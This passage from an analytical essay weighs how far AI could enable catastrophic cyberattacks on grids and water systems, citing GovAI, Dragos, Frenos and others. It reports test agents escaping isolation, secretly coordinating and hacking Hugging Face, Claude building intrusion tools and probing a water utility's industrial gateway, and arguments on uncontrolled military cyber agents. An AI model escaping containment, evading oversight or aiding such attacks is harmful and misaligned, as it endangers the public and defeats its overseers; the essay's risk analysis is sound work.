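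The reply is persuasive because software is easy to copy. A state that wants to attack 100 plants today needs about 100 times the skilled labour that one plant would take, minus whatever work it can reuse. If an AI system could do the whole job at one plant, its owner could run 100 copies, and the shortage of experts would largely disappear. GovAI's finding that organisation is the main constraint would then be a reason for concern, because AI agents are getting better at planning and dividing up work.

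However, copying the AI would not remove every obstacle. A hundred copies would still need information about a hundred plants, and some of that information has never been written down. The copies may also all make the same mistake, and each intrusion adds to the risk of discovery unless the AI is much stealthier than human hackers. The superweapon claim also leaves out a step, because an AI that can attack one waterworks unaided would have to become far more capable to keep 100 million people without power for a week.

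### Who would want to do it?

An attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out. Lloyd's considered the possible attackers in 2015 and ruled most of them out. Criminal gangs might develop the skill but would struggle to profit from a blackout. Activists lacked the organisation, and a lone insider lacked the resources. Terrorists had tended to prefer attacks that kill many people directly. State hacking teams were one of the few remaining groups able to cause a blackout, but they had strong reasons not to attack.

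AI would make an attack easier for all of these groups, but it wouldn't change what they stood to gain. A gang that can extort money from one company has little reason to black out fifteen states. Terrorists are more worrying. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small non-state groups may be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. At present, though, such groups are also the least capable of carrying out an attack.

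GovAI accepts that AI could change this but doubts that the grid would then be the main worry. AI systems that let lower-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would likely also pose more serious risks in other domains, most obviously biology. In a study summarised in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Luca Righetti supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to produce a dangerous virus by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. Righetti put the expected cost at 12,000 extra deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. If AI created a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year. Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, but it would have to be more than 100 times too high for the blackout's expected cost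 to be larger.

GovAI argues that the strongest states, by contrast, may already have the capacity for such an attack, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

States' behavior so far fits this fairly well. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes strong evidence that China has broken into American energy systems and positioned itself there without causing outages. It also mentions reports that US Cyber Command turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 to support the military operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. In that case the attacker was already using force and had little to fear from retaliation.

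Even a state that does attack may prefer to limit the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a leading state team that wants the option of hitting a large part of the US grid during a crisis. The team cuts off power to about a million customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. By the Dragos and Brattle figure, a million customers lose about $390 million a day, so even this attack would have to last about five days to cost $2 billion.

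Kevin Mandia, founder of the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, also expects attackers to be selective, but for a practical reason. In Axios' *The Big One*, which collects the views of former officials and security experts, he predicted an attack on a few specific targets or one industry, because an attacker would gain little by using its best tools on every target at once. Once attackers use a secret way into a system, defenders can find and close it, so a state that used all its secret entry points on one day would have few left for the rest of the war.

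Deterrence does not prevent accidents. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that a state with existing access to food or water systems might cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. Deterrence may also work less well on states such as North Korea, which are more capable than a terrorist group but have less to lose than a great power. Such states are hard to place in GovAI's argument. AI could give them an ability they now lack, and they might be desperate enough to use it.

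### Why $10 billion may be the better threshold

AI developers and governments use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. By the time a model could help a weak group cause such a blackout, its other dangers would probably have justified strict controls already. The benefit of keeping the model from a top-tier state is unclear.

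GovAI suggests that $10 billion in damage may be a more useful threshold for grid attacks, because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to ten million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours, so an attacker who could start a cascading blackout but not sustain it might cause that much damage. The accidental blackout of 2003 may have come close. The threshold is still demanding, because a $10 billion attack would be about 1,400 times the size of the Ukrainian outage under the same six-hour assumption.

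A cyberattack has already caused damage on that scale, mostly by wiping office computers. The White House estimated that NotPetya, Russian malware that spread out of Ukraine in 2017, cost more than $10 billion worldwide. A threshold stated only in dollars would not distinguish NotPetya from an equally costly regional blackout, though the blackout would be far more likely to kill people.

It also matters whether a threshold applies to one attack or to a year of attacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed a "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year worldwide. That total combines many separate crimes, all of which could be far smaller than the attack in GovAI's scenario.

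Some of the former officials who spoke to Axios thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one. Ten attacks that each caused $10 billion in damage would do as much economic harm as one that caused $100 billion, and the attackers would not have to hit hundreds of sites on the same day. But defenders could learn from each attack before the next, and the victim would have more time to work out who was responsible.

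## How much of an attack can AI carry out on its own?

Autonomy is how much of an operation an AI system carries out without human direction. Attackers might run many copies of an AI system to make up for the shortage of coordination that GovAI found, but whether this would work depends largely on the system's autonomy. A separate worry is that an autonomous system might attack infrastructure without anyone telling it to.

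### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes the most detailed argument from autonomy. A MAICA is a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar complain that AI safety researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues, rarely explain how an AI system that escaped control would do large-scale damage. They try to explain how, and argue that it wouldn't require superintelligence.

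Their argument follows the seven steps of the Cyber Kill Chain, a general model of a cyberattack from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For the first six steps, from researching the target to setting up a hidden channel for sending instructions, they cite AI tools that they think can already work on their own or nearly so. Some of the evidence comes from research prototypes, and some from reports by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that hackers had asked chatbots for help, which shows people using AI rather than AI working alone.

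The seventh step is achieving the attacker's goal once inside the network. Dubber and Lazar called autonomous decision-making the weakest link at this step, because success in tidy hacking contests is weak evidence of how AI would perform in messy real networks. They thought the remaining problem was mostly combining specialised tools under a reliable planner, which they considered plausible but not yet achieved.

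For an attack on a power station, though, most of the difficulty is in that last step, which covers the whole second stage of Assante and Lee's industrial model, from development to delivery. Dubber and Lazar's worked example does not address this difficulty. Their imaginary agent disrupts an election by wiping the voter rolls and their backups eight days before the vote, which would be serious but requires no knowledge of machinery.

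Dubber and Lazar argue that states would build such agents anyway, because threatening electricity, fuel and water gives a state leverage over its rivals. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the state's leaders or cuts it off. Dubber and Lazar expect these pressures to push states into fielding agents before fully testing them. A malfunctioning robot weapon eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent can copy itself and keep going. If they are right, deterrence offers less protection than it seems to, because the threat of retaliation cannot restrain a weapon that its owner no longer controls.

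### Computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Worms have done this for decades without AI, so AI's role would be to help more people build them. In the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data.

GovAI found no single technical bottleneck for attacks on the grid, but Halstead and Righetti think worms do have one. They call it an "elite exploit", meaning a way into widely used software that lets a worm spread without the user doing anything and gives the attacker extensive remote control. Their main evidence is close to a natural experiment. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms.

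Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Without those limits, either might have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. That is GovAI's threshold for a grid catastrophe, and reaching it with a worm would not require anyone to organise attacks on a hundred different plants.

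One study surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to estimate how much AI would add to the risk from computer worms. Respondents were asked to assume that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. Under these assumptions, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, so these figures are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

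The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 over its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploitation matters most here because Halstead and Righetti had identified it as the bottleneck.

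They did not think AI had met their bar when they wrote, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. That may soon change. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. At that lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview in late 2026, or somewhat later at building exploits, where Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

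All of these estimates concern the economic cost of lost data. A worm that wiped a utility's office computers would be expensive, but the utility might well keep supplying power.

### A swarm that takes over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the most dramatic version of the argument. He worried in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the entire internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

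He was extrapolating from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, summarises the findings of METR, an independent evaluator. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack, dividing up the work and sharing discoveries. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the group.

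Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage, and that abilities are growing faster because AI now helps build its successors. No human organised the 700 agents, so the incident is the best evidence so far that AI could coordinate a large attack, although the target was one company's ordinary computers rather than infrastructure.

Security specialists quickly objected, and Sabin (2026) collected their replies for Axios in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought a takeover nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Lloyd's made a similar point about power stations. This is a good objection to the claim that agents could take over the entire internet, but it does less to undermine the damage estimate. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel,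 another security company, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. A recent accident supports his point. US officials blamed rushed software updates for outages in November that grounded all US air traffic and blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, Wilson (2026) reported for the Financial Times in *The AI cyber threat is already here*.

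Rob T. Lee, then at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed to the cost of computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked devices do the work, but an AI swarm also needs models and the hardware to run them. If it uses a commercial model, the company providing the model can detect the swarm and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computing. These constraints also count against Dubber and Lazar's claim that software weapons avoid the logistics that limit physical ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, suggested in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that an AI system could get around them by renting or hacking hardware elsewhere, so that its developer could no longer switch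 it off. But it would probably need data-centre hardware, which is scarcer than home routers and has owners who monitor their bills.

Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained that Amodei's reasoning was missing steps, and called the malicious swarm "far-fetched". The criticism seems fair, because Amodei gives a date and a damage figure but few specifics about how agents would get from one breached company to the whole internet. Others dispute what the July incident shows. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the test environment's security was extremely lax and that training had rewarded the agents for communicating. If so, better isolation might prevent a repeat, but it would not stop someone from deliberately setting such agents on a target.

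Robert M. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos. Dragos (2026) announced in November that Rob T. Lee, a different person, had joined the company and would report to him. Robert M. Lee thinks that AI leaders' focus on theoretical worst cases distracts from the crime and warfare that AI already assists. He told Wilson that the threat was less bad than people wanted to imagine but "worse than most people realise". In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warns that adversaries are already operating inside industrial environments, with state-backed groups mapping the control loops that keep physical processes steady. It is hard to show that concern about worst cases reduces attention to current threats, and taking an exposed device off the internet makes an operator safer from both.

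### From computers to physical plant

ABC News reported that an AI takeover of the internet could mean attacks on electricity grids, water, transport and financial institutions. But taking over every internet-connected computer would not give the AI access to the control networks for grids and water systems that operators keep separate from the internet. Where these networks are connected, the AI would still have to know which commands cause lasting harm.

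Attackers may not need that knowledge if stopping the computers is enough to stop the plant. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. For the rest, a long outage of the control computers could interrupt service.

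The step from computers to physical equipment is also short when the control device is on the public internet. A series of attacks on US water systems in 2026, which caused limited disruption, shows roughly what an attacker can do in that position. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that hackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

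AI probably played some part in the attacks on the water systems. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had been central to the attacks. In Sabin's account, the officials did not say outright that the attackers had used the script on the water systems. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, said that attackers might once have had to obtain such a device or study its manuals before targeting it. AI can save them much of that work because the manuals are written down, but it helps less with the unwritten knowledge of a particular plant that Slayton described. Nothing in Sabin's account suggests that AI chose the targets or ran the attacks.

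Some physical attacks need hardly any such knowledge. Wilson describes hackers who turned up the temperature on hundreds of supermarket freezers across Europe. When the damaging command is that obvious, an attacker can cause damage at hundreds of sites with or without AI. Keeping a region without electricity is much harder.

### The Mexican water utility

The best-documented case of AI looking for a route into a control system comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security, which recovered the attacker's materials, asked Dragos to help analyse the utility breach. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

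The attacker used two commercial AI systems. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and tested the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main tool, which Claude kept revising as parts failed, was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Dragos judged that AI had cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours.

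The human attacker set Claude's tasks and, after the initial break-in at the utility in January, told it to gather intelligence across the office network. Nothing indicated that the attacker was looking for industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude came across a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control systems and the office network. Without being prompted about industrial systems, Claude identified the gateway, classified it as a valuable target and looked for a way through it to the control systems.

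Claude found that a single password protected the gateway's login page. It went through the vendor's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords, including some specific to the utility. It then ran many automated login attempts. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

The case partly supports both sides. An attacker with no apparent interest in industrial equipment tried to break into it within hours of getting into the office network, because Claude had pointed it out. That undermines the idea that most intruders will never find such equipment. But the attempt did not get past a password. If it had, Claude would still have had to work out how Monterrey's water system runs, and the case does not show how well it would have done.

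### Planning an industrial attack

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study by Frenos, a cybersecurity company, of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Researchers gave ten models information about potential targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a set objective. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

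Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. It is hard to know why the results varied so much. Some models may have been less willing to help rather than less able. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot compare the results with other tests.

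A 90% success rate at planning is high, but the models never had to carry out their plans. They were also given information about the target, which a real attacker would have to collect and might find incomplete or out of date. However, Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one might have raised the scores. Frenos could gain business from alarming results, which is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the test.

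### Which stages AI has performed

AI has now done most of the first of Assante and Lee's two stages in real intrusions. In Mexico, it explored the network, built the tools and picked out the industrial target under a human's general direction. The OpenAI agents chose a victim and broke in without any human direction, though their target was not industrial.

For the second stage, AI can draft a plan, at least when someone supplies the information, and AI-written code may have helped people tamper with exposed water equipment. But no public case or test described here shows an AI system developing an attack for a particular plant, testing it on realistic equipment and then causing physical damage without human direction. Dragos said its investigations had found no adversary using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offered no new abilities specific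 to industrial systems.

Even in ordinary crime, full autonomy seems rare. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, told Wilson that it had tracked 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026 and that AI had not run any of them by itself. But this may be changing, since Sabin reported in September that Google and Anthropic had found several state and criminal groups using swarms of agents to automate attacks. The public also knows least about the most capable attackers. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best exploits, and points out that outsiders see only the exploits such states use.
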